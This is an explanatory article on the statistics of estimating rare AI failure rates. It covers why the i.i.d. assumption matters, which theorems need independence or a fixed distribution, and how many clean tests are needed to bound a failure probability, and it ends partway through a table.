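# Estimating rare AI failures when test samples are not independent and identically distributed

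## What are i.i.d. samples, and why do risk estimates rely on them?

To estimate how often a machine-learning system will fail, an evaluator tests it on a limited set of inputs, counts the failures, and infers the failure rate on the inputs it meets later. The usual methods assume that the test inputs are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). This means that every input comes from the same distribution and that knowing one input doesn't help predict another. The rarer the failure, the more the estimate depends on this assumption. An evaluator who sees fifty failures in a thousand tests can base the estimate partly on those failures, but one who sees none has to rely almost entirely on the assumption.

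Suppose an AI assistant has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a dangerous answer to any request. The probability that it passes 1,000 safety tests without a failure is 0.999999 to the power of 1,000, or about 99.9%. If its chance of a dangerous answer were a hundred times higher, it would still have about a 90% chance of passing them all. Yet even at one in a million, it would give about 1,000 dangerous answers over a billion requests. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, users sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, or a billion in under ten hours.

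### The terms

A *distribution* is a set of possibilities with a probability attached to each. For a fair die, the possibilities are the six faces, each with a probability of one in six. For the assistant, they are all the requests that could arrive, some more probable than others, and nobody can list them all. A *random sample* is a set of cases drawn at random from the distribution according to those probabilities. Draws are *independent* if the outcome of one does not change the probabilities for any other, and *identically distributed* if they all come from the same distribution.

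Either property can fail while the other holds. If an evaluator picks one prompt at random and tests twenty rewordings of it, the results are far from independent, because an assistant that refuses the first wording will probably refuse the rest. Tests from January and requests from June may be independent but still come from different distributions, because people ask for different things in June.

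The *expected value* of a random quantity is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities. For a fair six-sided die it is 3.5, which no single roll can produce. The *failure probability*, p, is the chance that one use of the system, drawn from a stated distribution, ends in the failure of interest. Because p depends on the distribution as well as the system, the same system can have a different p when the mix of requests changes. Evaluators draw inputs from the *test distribution*, while the system in use meets inputs from the *deployment distribution*. The simplest risk estimates assume that the two are the same.

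A *confidence level* is how often a statistical procedure succeeds over repeated use. *What are confidence intervals?*, a handbook page from the US standards institute NIST, explains that if someone sampled the same population many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. For safety, a one-sided interval is usually more relevant because the concern is how high p could be. After 1,000 tests with no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on p is about three in a thousand, which would mean three million dangerous answers in a billion. The confidence level accounts for bad luck in sampling, but not for the possibility that the tests came from the wrong distribution.

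### The law of large numbers

The average of ten die rolls might be 2.8 or 4.1, but the average of ten thousand rolls will almost certainly be between 3.45 and 3.55. By the law of large numbers, the average of many samples approaches the expected value under certain conditions, the most familiar being that the samples are i.i.d. with a finite expected value. Only the average converges, not the total. The number of heads in 1,000 flips of a fair coin is typically about 16 away from half. In a million flips it is typically about 500 away, although the proportion of heads is much closer to 50%. This difference matters when counting harm, because people suffer the total.

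*A Tricentenary history of the Law of Large Numbers* (Seneta, 2013) traces the law to a theorem by Jacob Bernoulli that appeared in 1713. Much like a modern evaluator, Bernoulli wanted to approximate an unknown probability by an observed frequency, and to know how many observations that takes. His letters with Leibniz, *Correspondence Regarding the Art of Conjecturing*, give the example of an urn that holds twice as many white pebbles as black. Someone who does not know the ratio draws a pebble, notes its colour, puts it back and draws again. Bernoulli could calculate how many draws would make it a thousand times more probable than not that the observed ratio fell between 199:100 and 201:100. The draws are i.i.d. because the pebble is put back each time, so the urn's contents are the same for every draw and the result of one draw does not affect the next.

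Bernoulli wanted to apply his method to human mortality, but Leibniz doubted that it would carry over. Leibniz wrote in 1703 that new diseases keep appearing, so no number of recorded deaths sets limits on what people will die of in future. Bernoulli replied that a body contains diseases much as an urn contains pebbles, but he conceded that if diseases multiply over time, someone has to make new observations. That concession is a large one for AI testing, because an assistant whose users keep finding new things to ask it resembles Leibniz's changing diseases more than Bernoulli's urn.

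Risk assessment uses the law in two places. One is the inference from test results to p. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes the assumption explicit for language models: the questions in an evaluation are random draws from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions, so the average score on the questions at hand estimates the average over all of them. For pass-or-fail scores with average s̄ on n questions, the standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the truth) is

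$$\sqrt{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})/n}.$$

If the assistant passes all 1,000 tests, this formula returns zero, so the assistant would seem to have a failure rate of exactly zero, with no uncertainty. Miller recommends the formula for evaluations with many questions. It works well when both passes and failures are plentiful, but rare failures require other methods.

NIST's *New Report* (2026) draws a related distinction between *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the fixed questions of a test, and *generalized accuracy*, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. The developer knows that the assistant's benchmark accuracy on the 1,000 tests is 100%, but the users' safety depends on its generalized accuracy. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists three conditions that together suffice for inferring generalized accuracy from benchmark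 accuracy: the evaluation data must be independent of the model, the samples must be i.i.d., and there must be enough of them for the purpose. It adds that weaker conditions are sometimes enough, though they often require larger samples.

Forecasts also rely on independence. An analyst multiplies the failure probability p by the number of uses and the harm per failure, then treats the product as a forecast of the total harm in deployment. This works well for a billion independent requests with p at one in a million. About 95% of such deployments would produce between roughly 940 and 1,060 dangerous answers, close to the expected 1,000, because random variation mostly cancels out across so many independent requests.

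### Choosing a model by its average loss

Machine learning depends on the same reasoning before anyone tests anything, because training is itself a choice based on an average. A *loss* is a number that measures how far a model's output is from the right answer, for example 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The designer would like to minimise the *risk*, the expected loss over the distribution of inputs X and right answers Y:

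$$R(h) = \mathbb{E}[L(h(X), Y)],$$

where h is the model and L the loss. Since nobody has the distribution, the designer computes the average loss over m training examples instead,

$$\hat{R}(h) = \frac{L(h(x_1), y_1) + \dots + L(h(x_m), y_m)}{m},$$

and picks the model for which it is lowest. This is *empirical risk minimisation*. Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, gives the classic account, and it starts from inputs that come independently from a "fixed but unknown distribution".

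The law of large numbers is not enough by itself here, because the designer chooses the model after looking at the data. Suppose 1,024 models answer yes-or-no questions by flipping a coin. On average, one of them will answer all ten training questions correctly, but its error rate on new questions will still be 50%. Vapnik shows that the method is sound only if the average loss converges to the true risk uniformly, meaning for all candidate models at once. When there are few training examples relative to the variety of candidates, even zero training error does not guarantee a small probability of error.

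The same thing can happen to a safety test. If the developers kept patching the assistant until it passed the 1,000 tests, the tests have become training data, and the clean record is a training score. The first of Freiesleben and Zezulka's conditions rules this out.

These methods were developed on problems such as Vapnik's example of reading digits from US mail, which had 9,709 training images and 2,007 test images. A neural network trained by empirical risk minimisation misread 5.1% of the test images. That is about a hundred errors, enough to estimate the error rate to within about a percentage point. The task did not require estimating the rate of an error that happens once in a million digits, and 2,007 images would have been too few to do so.

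### The objection from safety engineering

An early statement of the problem within machine learning appears in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, where Varshney (2016) observed that the field's basic principles rest on average losses and law-of-large-numbers arguments, which may not fully apply where safety is at stake. In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) borrow a definition of safety from safety engineering. For outcomes bad enough to count as harm, safety means reducing both *risk* (the expected cost when the probabilities are known) and *epistemic uncertainty* (ignorance of the probabilities themselves). They give three reasons why empirical risk minimisation addresses risk but not epistemic uncertainty.

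The training samples may not come from the true distribution, and the designer may be unable to find out which distribution they do come from. The standard corrections can't be used in that case. In surgical robotics, for example, the recordings available for training often show well-trained surgeons performing elementary suturing, while real operations involve much more. In another project, a model built to predict which IBM employees would resign learned a pattern created by contracts that tied staff to the company for a fixed period after an acquisition. The pattern was real in the data but would disappear once that period ended.

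Even samples from the right distribution can miss large parts of it. The training set may contain no examples of some rare inputs, and the model's behaviour on them then depends on assumptions built into its design. For example, the resignation data might contain one employee in Australia who had gone 17 years without promotion, and nobody similar. Test sets can miss rare inputs in the same way. Suppose one request in 100,000 is of some unusual kind and the assistant fails on a tenth of those, so overall p is again one in a million. There is a 99% chance that 1,000 tests include no request of that kind, but a billion requests will include about 10,000.

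Their remaining reason is that a deployed system meets a finite number of cases, while the expected loss is an average over infinitely many hypothetical ones. The harm the system does can therefore be much greater than expected, even if the model is the best possible. Suppose a clinic uses a diagnostic model with a true error rate of 1% on twenty patients. There is an 18% chance of at least one wrong diagnosis, which would make the error rate among those patients at least five times the expected rate. Varshney suggests that for a handful of patients the maximum error matters more than the average.

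Varshney and Alemzadeh also cite a collision between a car on autopilot and a white truck under a bright sky. It caused the first known death in over 130 million miles of the system's use, so the observed fatality rate before it was zero.

The argument identifies where the standard reasoning can fail but doesn't measure how badly. Its division of applications into two types is also dated. Varshney defined Type A applications as those where decisions are consequential and few, and Type B as those where stakes are low and volumes huge, such as choosing which news story to put at the top of a web page. For Type B, evaluation on millions or billions of clicks leaves little uncertainty. A general-purpose assistant has Type B volume, but some of its answers have Type A consequences. High volume alone also doesn't make the number of failures predictable. If p were one in a billion, a billion requests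 would produce one failure on average, but the chance of none is 37% and the chance of two or more is 26%. The count is predictable only when the expected number of failures is large, and everyone hopes that number is small for the worst outcomes.

### Three separate difficulties

These arguments conflate problems that need different remedies. The simplest is having **too few samples**. Even if the 1,000 tests were perfect random draws from the requests the assistant will receive, they would be too few to detect a one-in-a-million failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) isolate this problem by assuming that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Even then, an evaluation of hundreds or thousands of queries can miss failures because deployment involves billions. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur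 (2026) measures the strength of a clean result by how much more probable it is for a safer model than for a more dangerous one. By that measure, 1,000 clean tests barely distinguish a p of one in a million from a p of half that, since a clean result is only about 0.05% more probable at the lower rate. More tests would help, but running enough of them would be too expensive.

More tests of the same kind do not help much when the samples are not i.i.d. If the 1,000 tests are twenty rewordings each of fifty prompts, the evaluator may have little more than fifty results' worth of evidence. If all the tests are in English but half the requests are not, a million more English tests will give a very precise estimate of the failure rate on English requests, but not on all requests. Kaur treats representative inputs as a requirement separate from sample size, and adds that robustness has to extend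 beyond the specific prompts in the test, so that a pass shows more than that the model has learned to pass those prompts.

Finally, **averages may not describe the harm**. Suppose the developer learns that p is exactly one in a million. If each request carries its own independent chance of failure, about 1,000 dangerous answers will follow. But the same p could come from a hidden flaw that has a one in a thousand chance of existing and, if it exists, makes a million of the billion answers dangerous. The expected number of dangerous answers is still 1,000, but there is a 999 in 1,000 chance of none and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a million. This example also violates independence, so the difficulties can overlap. Even when failures are independent, p does not reflect their severity. A thousand failures that each waste an hour of someone's time and a thousand failures of which one kills many people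 have the same p, and tests that record only pass or fail cannot distinguish them.

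## Which results need independence, and which need a fixed distribution?

Most of the theorems behind risk estimates need weaker assumptions than i.i.d. sampling, although textbooks usually state them for i.i.d. samples. Several hold when tests have different failure probabilities, and some hold when tests are dependent, so the assumptions an evaluator has to check depend on which theorem the estimate uses.

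### The laws of large numbers

If each test is recorded as 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, the average of n outcomes is the observed failure rate. Under the *weak law of large numbers*, the probability that this average differs from its expected value by more than any fixed margin goes to zero as n grows. Under the *strong law*, with probability one, the average eventually comes within any fixed margin of its expected value and stays there.

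The usual proof of the weak law is short and uses neither half of i.i.d. in full. It needs the outcomes to be *uncorrelated*, meaning that for every pair the expected product equals the product of the expected values. Independent variables are always uncorrelated, but uncorrelated variables can be dependent. The variance (the expected squared distance from the mean) of a sum of uncorrelated variables is the sum of their variances. If no single variance exceeds C, the average of n variables has a variance of at most C/n, and Chebyshev's inequality then gives

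$$P(|\bar{X} - \bar{\mu}| \ge \varepsilon) \le \frac{C}{n\varepsilon^2},$$

where μ̄ is the average of the n expected values. Nothing here requires those expected values to be equal. The variance of a pass-or-fail outcome is never more than 1/4, so for such tests the only real condition is the lack of correlation.

The requirement that results be uncorrelated is easy to violate. If an evaluator runs one prompt 1,000 times through a model that always gives the same answer, the average is exactly 0 or 1, and a million more runs won't change it. The condition on variance also matters, at least for quantities that can grow. *Kolmogoroff's Strong Law of Large Numbers holds for pairwise uncorrelated random variables* (Janisch, 2020) gives an independent sequence whose nth member is either n or 0, with equal probability. The latest terms are so large that the average never converges. It exceeds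 its expected value by at least a half with probability at least 1/4 at every n from 2 onwards.

Mathematicians have relaxed the strong law in much the same way. Etemadi proved in 1981 that for identically distributed variables with a finite expected value, *pairwise* independence is enough: any two variables must be independent, but three or more together need not be. Janisch drops the common distribution and asks only for uncorrelated variables, provided that they are bounded below, that the average of their expected values stays bounded, and that

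$$\sum_{n} \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X_n)}{n^2} < \infty.$$

Pass-or-fail outcomes satisfy all of these provisos automatically. For them, a lack of correlation gives the strong law as well as the weak one.

If losses can grow without limit, the weak law of large numbers can hold while the strong law fails. Suppose request number n causes a loss of n with probability 1/(n ln n), independently of the others, and no loss otherwise. At any particular late moment the average loss is very probably near zero, so the weak law holds. But every loss of size n raises the average over the first n requests to at least 1, and the chance of at least one loss between request N and request N² is about 50%, however large N is. With probability 1, infinitely many losses therefore occur, and the average keeps returning to 1 or more instead of settling at zero, so the strong law fails.

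### The central limit theorem

The laws of large numbers describe where the average goes, but an error bar requires the typical size of the miss. The usual source is the *central limit theorem*. If the variables are i.i.d. with mean μ and a finite, non-zero variance σ², then

$$\frac{\sqrt{n}\,(\bar{X}-\mu)}{\sigma}$$

approaches the standard normal distribution (the bell curve) as n grows. That is the justification for taking the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors as a 95% interval.

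The central limit theorem does not require a common distribution either. In Lindeberg's version, independent variables can have different distributions as long as no single variable contributes a noticeable share of the total variance. In an extreme violation of this condition, 999 of 1,000 tests cannot fail and the other fails half the time. The number of failures is then either 0 or 1, so its distribution does not resemble a bell curve.

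Independence is harder to give up. The central limit theorem has versions for sequences in which distant terms are nearly independent, but pairwise independence is not enough for it, though it is enough for the law of large numbers. *A counterexample to the central limit theorem for pairwise independent random variables* (Avanzi, Boglioni Beaulieu and colleagues, 2020) builds on an old example with coins. If you toss 100 fair coins and write 1 for each pair that matches and 0 for each pair that doesn't, you get 4,950 results, each equal to 1 with probability one half. Any two results are independent, but three may not be, because if coin A matches B and B matches C, then A must match C.

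If all 4,950 comparisons between pairs of 100 coin flips were independent, the number of matches would be roughly normal, with a mean of 2,475 and a standard deviation of 35, and there would be about a 24% chance of fewer than 2,450 matches. But fewer than 2,450 is impossible, because the minimum occurs with 50 heads and 50 tails, which produces exactly 2,450. Very high counts are also more likely than the normal distribution predicts. With many coins, the number of matches exceeds its mean by more than three standard deviations about 2.2% of the time, compared with 0.13% for a normal distribution. The same problem arises when an evaluator checks 100 answers for consistency by comparing every pair, because the 4,950 results depend on only 100 answers.

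Avanzi and colleagues extend the example to almost any distribution with finite variance, and their limit is always skewed, with a heavier tail than the normal. The central limit theorem can also fail when any three variables are independent. Raič (2025), in *A completion of counterexamples to the classical central limit theorem*, proved that for every non-constant distribution with finite variance, there is such a sequence whose limit is not normal.

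### Why rare failures break it first

Even with i.i.d. samples, the normal approximation from the central limit theorem needs many tests to become accurate when failures are rare. Its accuracy depends on the expected number of failures, np, rather than on the number of tests alone. When np is 1, a normal curve with the right mean and standard deviation puts 16% of its probability below zero failures.

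The standard error does worse, because the evaluator has to estimate it from the same results. When no test fails, Miller's formula gives a standard error of zero, so the 95% interval shrinks to a single point. If p is one in 1,000 and the evaluator runs 1,000 tests, this happens 37% of the time, so the interval contains the true p only about 63% of the time. For the assistant whose p is one in a million, the interval from 1,000 tests contains p about 0.1% of the time. A million tests would raise that to 63%. *Fast Universal Algorithms for Robustness Analysis* (2008) describes the same problem in control engineering, where normal intervals for rare events can contain the true value much less often than their stated level, even in very large samples.

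Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, used simulations to measure how often confidence intervals for small language-model evaluations contain the true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1, then simulated 200 evaluations for each accuracy at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). At 100 questions, the 95% intervals based on the central limit theorem contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, so they missed it 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. These intervals did worse on smaller evaluations. Intervals made by resampling the data (the *bootstrap*) also did poorly.

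Two alternatives, the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval, came close to the stated level at every size. The Wilson interval, a formula from 1927, does not shrink to zero width when every answer is right. The Bayesian interval starts from a uniform prior, which treats all accuracies between 0 and 1 as equally probable beforehand. Bowyer and colleagues also applied the methods to a real tool-use benchmark of 20 questions, where some of the standard intervals extended beyond 100% and others had zero width.

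Bowyer and colleagues simulated questions in groups that shared a difficulty, such as several questions about one passage. In small samples, only a Bayesian model of the groups gave intervals with the right coverage, while the ordinary standard error and the version that corrects for clusters did not. This comparison favours the Bayesian method because the simulated data came from the same model and priors it assumed. When the true accuracies were drawn from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals lost some of their advantage, but their coverage generally stayed at or above that of the standard intervals.

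Bowyer and colleagues argue against relying on standard intervals even when their assumptions might hold, because nobody can easily tell in advance how many questions are enough and the alternatives require nothing extra. They avoid naming a hard threshold, although the paper's full title advises against the central limit theorem for "fewer than a few hundred datapoints". That threshold would be far too low for rare failures. Their simulation also understates the problem for rare failures, because only about 1% of the simulated models had a true failure rate below 1%. The 92.5% figure therefore mostly reflects models that fail often.

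The approximation suited to rare failures is the *Poisson distribution*, in which the probability of exactly k failures is

$$P(k) = e^{-\lambda}\frac{\lambda^k}{k!},$$

where λ is the expected number. For n independent tests with failure probabilities p₁ to pₙ, λ is their sum. Chen and Röllin (2013), in *Approximating dependent rare events*, trace the idea to de Moivre in 1712 and review how large the error can be. By a bound that Le Cam published in 1960, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of any set of counts to within

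$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i^2.$$

The Poisson approximation allows the failure probabilities pᵢ to differ, as long as each is small. Its error is at most the sum of their squares, which is 0.001 for 1,000 tests at one in 1,000. A later refinement divides this sum by λ, the expected number of failures, when λ is greater than 1. The approximation is still good for a billion requests at one in a million, where λ is 1,000. It fails when an individual probability is large. For a single test with a failure probability of one half, it gives a 9% chance of two or more failures, which is impossible.

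The chance of no failures can still be close to e^(−λ) when some tests depend on each other. In a version of the theorem that Chen and Röllin take from Arratia, Goldstein and Gordon, the analyst lists for each test the neighbours whose outcomes may be related to it and treats the rest as independent of it. When λ is at most 1, the error in the estimate e^(−λ) is at most the total of two sums. The first is the product of the two tests' failure probabilities, summed over every pairing of a test with one of its neighbours, where each test counts as its own neighbour. The second is the probability that both tests fail, summed over the same pairings except those of a test with itself.

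In the example of 1,000 tests made up of twenty rewordings of each of fifty prompts, let p be one in 1,000. If the rewordings fail independently, the error in the Poisson estimate is at most 0.04. If all twenty rewordings of a prompt always fail together, the bound on the error is about 19, which is useless because a probability can't be off by more than 1. The estimate is in fact wrong in that case, since it gives a 37% chance of a clean record when the true chance is 95%.

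### Bounds that hold at any sample size

An evaluator can avoid limits and approximations altogether. *Hoeffding's inequality* applies to independent variables that each lie within known bounds. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives the general form, in which every variable may have its own range. For pass-or-fail tests it becomes

$$P(\bar{p} - \bar{X} \ge t) \le e^{-2nt^2},$$

where p̄ is the average of the n failure probabilities. Bancal and Sekatski (2022), in *Simple Buehler-optimal confidence intervals on the average success probability*, use the inequality for exactly this purpose, since it gives a valid interval for the average when every trial has a different probability. The inequality is true for every n, so there is no question of whether the sample is large enough.

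The inequality gives a loose bound for rare failures because it also has to cover outcomes as variable as fair coin tosses, and rare failures vary far less. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound is 3.9%, about thirteen times the 0.3% quoted in the previous section. Lowering the bound to one in a million would require about 1.5 trillion tests without a failure.

The inequality requires full independence; pairwise independence is not enough. If it applied to the 4,950 coin comparisons, the probability that every pair matches would be at most e^(−2475), or about 1 in 10^1075. The true probability is about 1 in 10^30, because every pair matches whenever all 100 coins land heads or all land tails. The inequality also requires correct bounds on the values. Suppose each request independently has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $2 million loss, so the expected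 loss is $2 per request. A sample of 1,000 requests will almost certainly show no loss. An analyst who assumed that losses lie between $0 and $1 would then conclude, with 95% confidence, that the expected loss is below four cents. Using the correct range, the analyst would conclude that it is below about $77,000, which is true but not very informative.

The *exact binomial bound* (or Clopper–Pearson bound) is much tighter because it uses the actual distribution of the count. After k failures in n tests, the 95% upper bound is the failure rate p at which the probability of k or fewer failures is 5%. With no failures, this means solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives 0.3% for 1,000 tests.

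Its derivation assumes that every test has the same p, and one might expect the bound to fail otherwise. For a clean record it becomes safer instead. If the tests are independent with failure probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of no failure is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i) \le (1-\bar{p})^n,$$

because the geometric mean of a set of numbers never exceeds their arithmetic mean. Two tests that each fail 10% of the time both pass with probability 81%. If one never fails and the other fails 20% of the time, the average is the same but the chance of two passes is 80%. Uneven probabilities make a clean record slightly harder to achieve, so whenever p̄ is above the bound, a clean record still has at most a 5% chance of occurring.

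*Confidence intervals for average success probabilities* (Mattner and Tasto, 2014) covers other failure counts. At any confidence level of 75% or more, the usual upper bound remains correct for p̄ unless all tests but one fail, an exception that hardly matters when failures are rare. The matching lower bound is not quite correct, although Mattner and Tasto list several published papers that assumed it was. Suppose one test out of 1,000 has about a 5.13% chance of failing and the others cannot fail. If that test fails, the nominal 95% lower bound excludes the true average, so the error rate is about 5.13% instead of 5%. Bancal and Sekatski give a corrected formula. The error is tiny, but it shows that unequal probabilities can invalidate a method's lower bound even when its upper bound remains valid.

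The arithmetic doesn't require a common distribution, but applying the result to new requests does, because p̄ is an average over only the tests that the evaluator ran. If the evaluator drew the prompts at random from the deployment distribution, then each test had the same probability p of failing before anyone knew its prompt, and the bound applies to p. If the evaluator wrote the prompts by hand, the bound applies only to that list. For a model that always answers a given prompt the same way, each pᵢ on a fixed list is either 0 or 1, so a clean record proves that p̄ is zero on that list but gives no information about other prompts.

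The arithmetic requires independence. If all 1,000 outcomes are copies of one coin toss, a system that fails half the time has a 50% chance of showing no failures, and the evaluator would then report a failure probability below 0.3%. If we assume only that the outcomes are uncorrelated, Chebyshev's inequality shows that the chance of no failures is at most (1 − p̄)/(np̄). After 1,000 tests without a failure, this gives an upper bound of about 2% on the average failure probability, which is six or seven times the bound under full independence. These calculations also assume that the number of tests is fixed in advance. An evaluator who may stop whenever the results look good needs other tools, such as bounds built on martingales.

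### Choosing from a list of models

Developers often test many versions and keep the best one, so a bound for a single version is not enough. For a finite list the repair is simple. Suppose there are M candidates, and someone fixed the list before seeing any test results. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that one particular candidate's true risk exceeds its test average by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). The chance that this happens to at least one candidate is at most M times that, however closely the candidates resemble one another. Setting the total equal to δ and solving for t gives the basic generalisation bound: with probability at least 1 − δ, every model h on the list satisfies

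$$R(h) \le \hat{R}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(M/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For the previous section's 1,024 coin-flipping models and ten questions, with δ at 5%, the added margin is 70 percentage points. The bound therefore shows only that the lucky model with a perfect score has an error rate below 70%, which is consistent with its true rate of 50%. With 1,000 questions, the margin falls to 7 percentage points.

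The same argument gives a tighter bound for models with no observed failures. A model with failure probability above ε passes n independent tests with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, so the chance that any such model on a list of M passes them all is at most M(1 − ε)ⁿ. If one of 1,024 versions passes all 1,000 tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure probability is about 1%, compared with 0.3% for a version tested alone. This increase is small for a choice among a thousand candidates because the bound depends on M only through its logarithm.

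The bound holds only if the list was fixed before testing. If the developer later adds a lookup table that stores the correct answers to the test questions, the table gets a perfect score, but its error rate on new questions can be anything. The patched assistant from the previous section also violates this condition, because it was not on the list when testing began. As with the exact bound, different questions may come from different distributions if R(h) means the average risk over those distributions. The bound applies to the error rate on new questions only if those questions come from the distribution that the tests represent.

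### When the average settles on a different number

Real outcomes often depend on each other in ways that no one can list pair by pair. *Stationarity* is a weaker condition that still allows a law of large numbers. A sequence is stationary if the joint probabilities for any run of consecutive outcomes are the same wherever the run begins. Every outcome then has the same distribution but may depend on earlier ones.

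By the *ergodic theorem*, the average of a stationary sequence with a finite expected value converges with probability one. The limit equals the expected value only if the sequence is also *ergodic*, which roughly means that it can't get trapped in one of several regimes with different long-run behaviour. Suppose a service starts in one of two configurations with equal probability. One never fails, and the other fails on 1% of requests. If the service has a 1% chance of switching each day, it is ergodic, and its long-run failure rate is 0.5%. Convergence is slow, though, and a week of testing has a 94% chance of covering only one configuration. If the service never switches, it is still stationary but no longer ergodic, and the average converges to either 0 or 1% instead of 0.5%.

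Without stationarity, the average failure rate may never converge. Suppose a system passes 10 requests, fails the next 100, passes the next 1,000, and continues in blocks that grow tenfold. Its failure rate so far will keep swinging between about 9% and 91%. The outcomes are trivially independent because each one is certain, and the average always equals its expected value, but that expected value keeps changing.

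*Exchangeability* is a stronger condition than stationarity but still weaker than i.i.d.: the joint probability of a set of outcomes is the same in any order. It suits an evaluator who has no reason to treat the seventh test differently from the seventieth. For infinite sequences of zeros and ones, de Finetti proved in 1931 that exchangeability has exactly one source. Kirsch (2018), in *An elementary proof of de Finetti's Theorem*, writes the result as

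$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \int_0^1 p^k(1-p)^{n-k}\,d\mu(p),$$

where k is the number of ones among x₁ to xₙ, and μ is a probability distribution over possible values of p. In words, the sequence behaves as if someone picked a value of p at random from μ and then produced independent outcomes with that p forever after. *Computable de Finetti measures* (2009) describes this as repeatedly flipping a coin whose weight comes from a random draw.

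Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 10% of the time and one that lands heads 90% of the time. Someone draws one coin and tosses it forever. Before the draw, every toss has a 50% chance of heads, so the tosses are identically distributed. They are not independent, because heads on the first toss makes the 90% coin more likely and raises the chance of heads on the second toss to 82%. The average converges to the drawn coin's rate, 10% or 90%, rather than to 50%. Kirsch proves the general result that the average of an exchangeable sequence converges in distribution to μ, the distribution of the underlying heads rate. *An Information-Theoretic Proof of a Finite de Finetti Theorem* (2021) also obtains a random limit, by applying the ergodic theorem to an infinite exchangeable sequence, which is stationary.

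A version of an AI model is like a coin from the bag. Suppose a developer's training process produces, in one case out of ten, a version that fails on 1% of requests, and otherwise a version that fails on one in a million. Averaged over the process, the failure probability is about one in 1,000. An evaluator takes a single version and runs 10,000 independent tests. Nine times out of ten, it is a version with the lower failure rate, the tests almost certainly find no failures, and the 95% upper bound is 0.03%. That bound is correct for the version tested but too low for the process by a factor of about three. If the evaluator repeated this with newly trained versions, the bound would be too low for the process about 90% of the time, although the method is supposed to err at most 5% of the time.

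More tests of the same version would make this worse, because they would tighten the bound around that version's failure rate rather than the rate for the process. To learn about the process, the evaluator has to test more independently trained versions. Even if a test could identify a bad version with certainty, the evaluator would need 29 versions to have a 95% chance of including at least one bad one. Successive releases of a commercial model are not exchangeable, because each one builds on the last and its developers change it deliberately. De Finetti's theorem therefore does not describe the series of releases, though it can still describe repeated tests of any one of them.

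De Finetti's theorem is exact only for exchangeable sequences that could go on forever. If you draw two pebbles without replacement from an urn holding one white and one black, the draws are exchangeable, but a white pebble on the first draw rules out white on the second. Flipping a coin of unknown bias twice can't reproduce this pattern, because a shared bias can't make the outcomes negatively correlated. *A Third Information-Theoretic Approach to Finite de Finetti Theorems* (2023) explains that the coin description is still approximately right for the first k of n outcomes when k is small compared with n. The approximation would work for 100 questions drawn at random from a benchmark of 100,000, but not for 900 drawn from a benchmark of 1,000.

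### The conditions side by side

| Result | Needs independence? | Needs one distribution? | Other conditions | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak law of large numbers | No, zero correlation is enough | No | Bounded variances | If all tests share one outcome, the average stays at 0 or 1 |
| Strong law of large numbers | No, zero correlation is enough for pass-or-fail tests | No | For other quantities, limits on size and variance | Ever larger losses keep pushing the average away |
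| Central limit theorem | Yes, or nearly so; pairwise independence is not enough | No, if no single test dominates the variance | Finite variance; many expected failures | Zero failures give a standard error of zero |
| Hoeffding's inequality | Yes | No | Known bounds on every value | The bound is very loose for rare failures, and false if the assumed range is too narrow |
| Exact binomial upper bound | Yes | No, it covers the average p̄ at usual confidence levels | Number of tests fixed in advance | Repeats of one outcome look like many clean tests |
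| Poisson approximation | Mostly; weak dependence among neighbours is tolerable | No | Every failure probability small | Failures that arrive in batches make a clean record far more likely than e^(−λ) |
| Generalisation bound for a finite list | Yes, between test examples | Only for predictions about new data | List fixed before testing; bounded loss | A model that has memorised the tests gets a perfect score |
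| Ergodic theorem | No | Yes, and stationarity | Finite expected value; ergodicity, if the limit is to equal it | The average settles on the rate of one regime |
| De Finetti's theorem | No, exchangeability is enough | Yes, exchangeability implies it | Infinite sequence | The average converges to the coin's rate, not the bag's |

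## How rare a failure can testing rule out when every assumption holds?

Suppose all the theorems' assumptions hold: each test is a random draw from the deployment distribution, the outcomes are independent, the evaluator chose the number of tests in advance, and the grader never misses a failure. The strength of the result then depends only on how many tests there are and how many fail.

### The rule of three

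A system with failure probability p passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean record, the 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which that probability has dropped to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation, known as the *rule of three*, works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, and ln 0.05 is −2.996. It is slightly cautious. After 10 tests without a failure, it gives a bound of 30%, while the exact bound is 26%. After 1,000, both bounds round to 0.3%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

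A bound of one in a million at 95% confidence therefore takes about 3 million clean tests, and one in 10,000 at 99% takes about 46,000. After n clean tests, the 95% bound still allows up to three expected failures in the next n uses. To show with 95% confidence that a deployment would produce less than one failure on average, a developer would need three times as many clean tests as the deployment has requests, or three billion tests for a billion requests.

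After k failures, the exact binomial bound is the p that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05.$$

Solving this for n gives the number of tests that would support a given claim:

| Failures in the tests | One in 10,000, 95% confidence | One in 10,000, 99% confidence | One in a million, 95% confidence | One in a million, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 3.0 million | 4.6 million |
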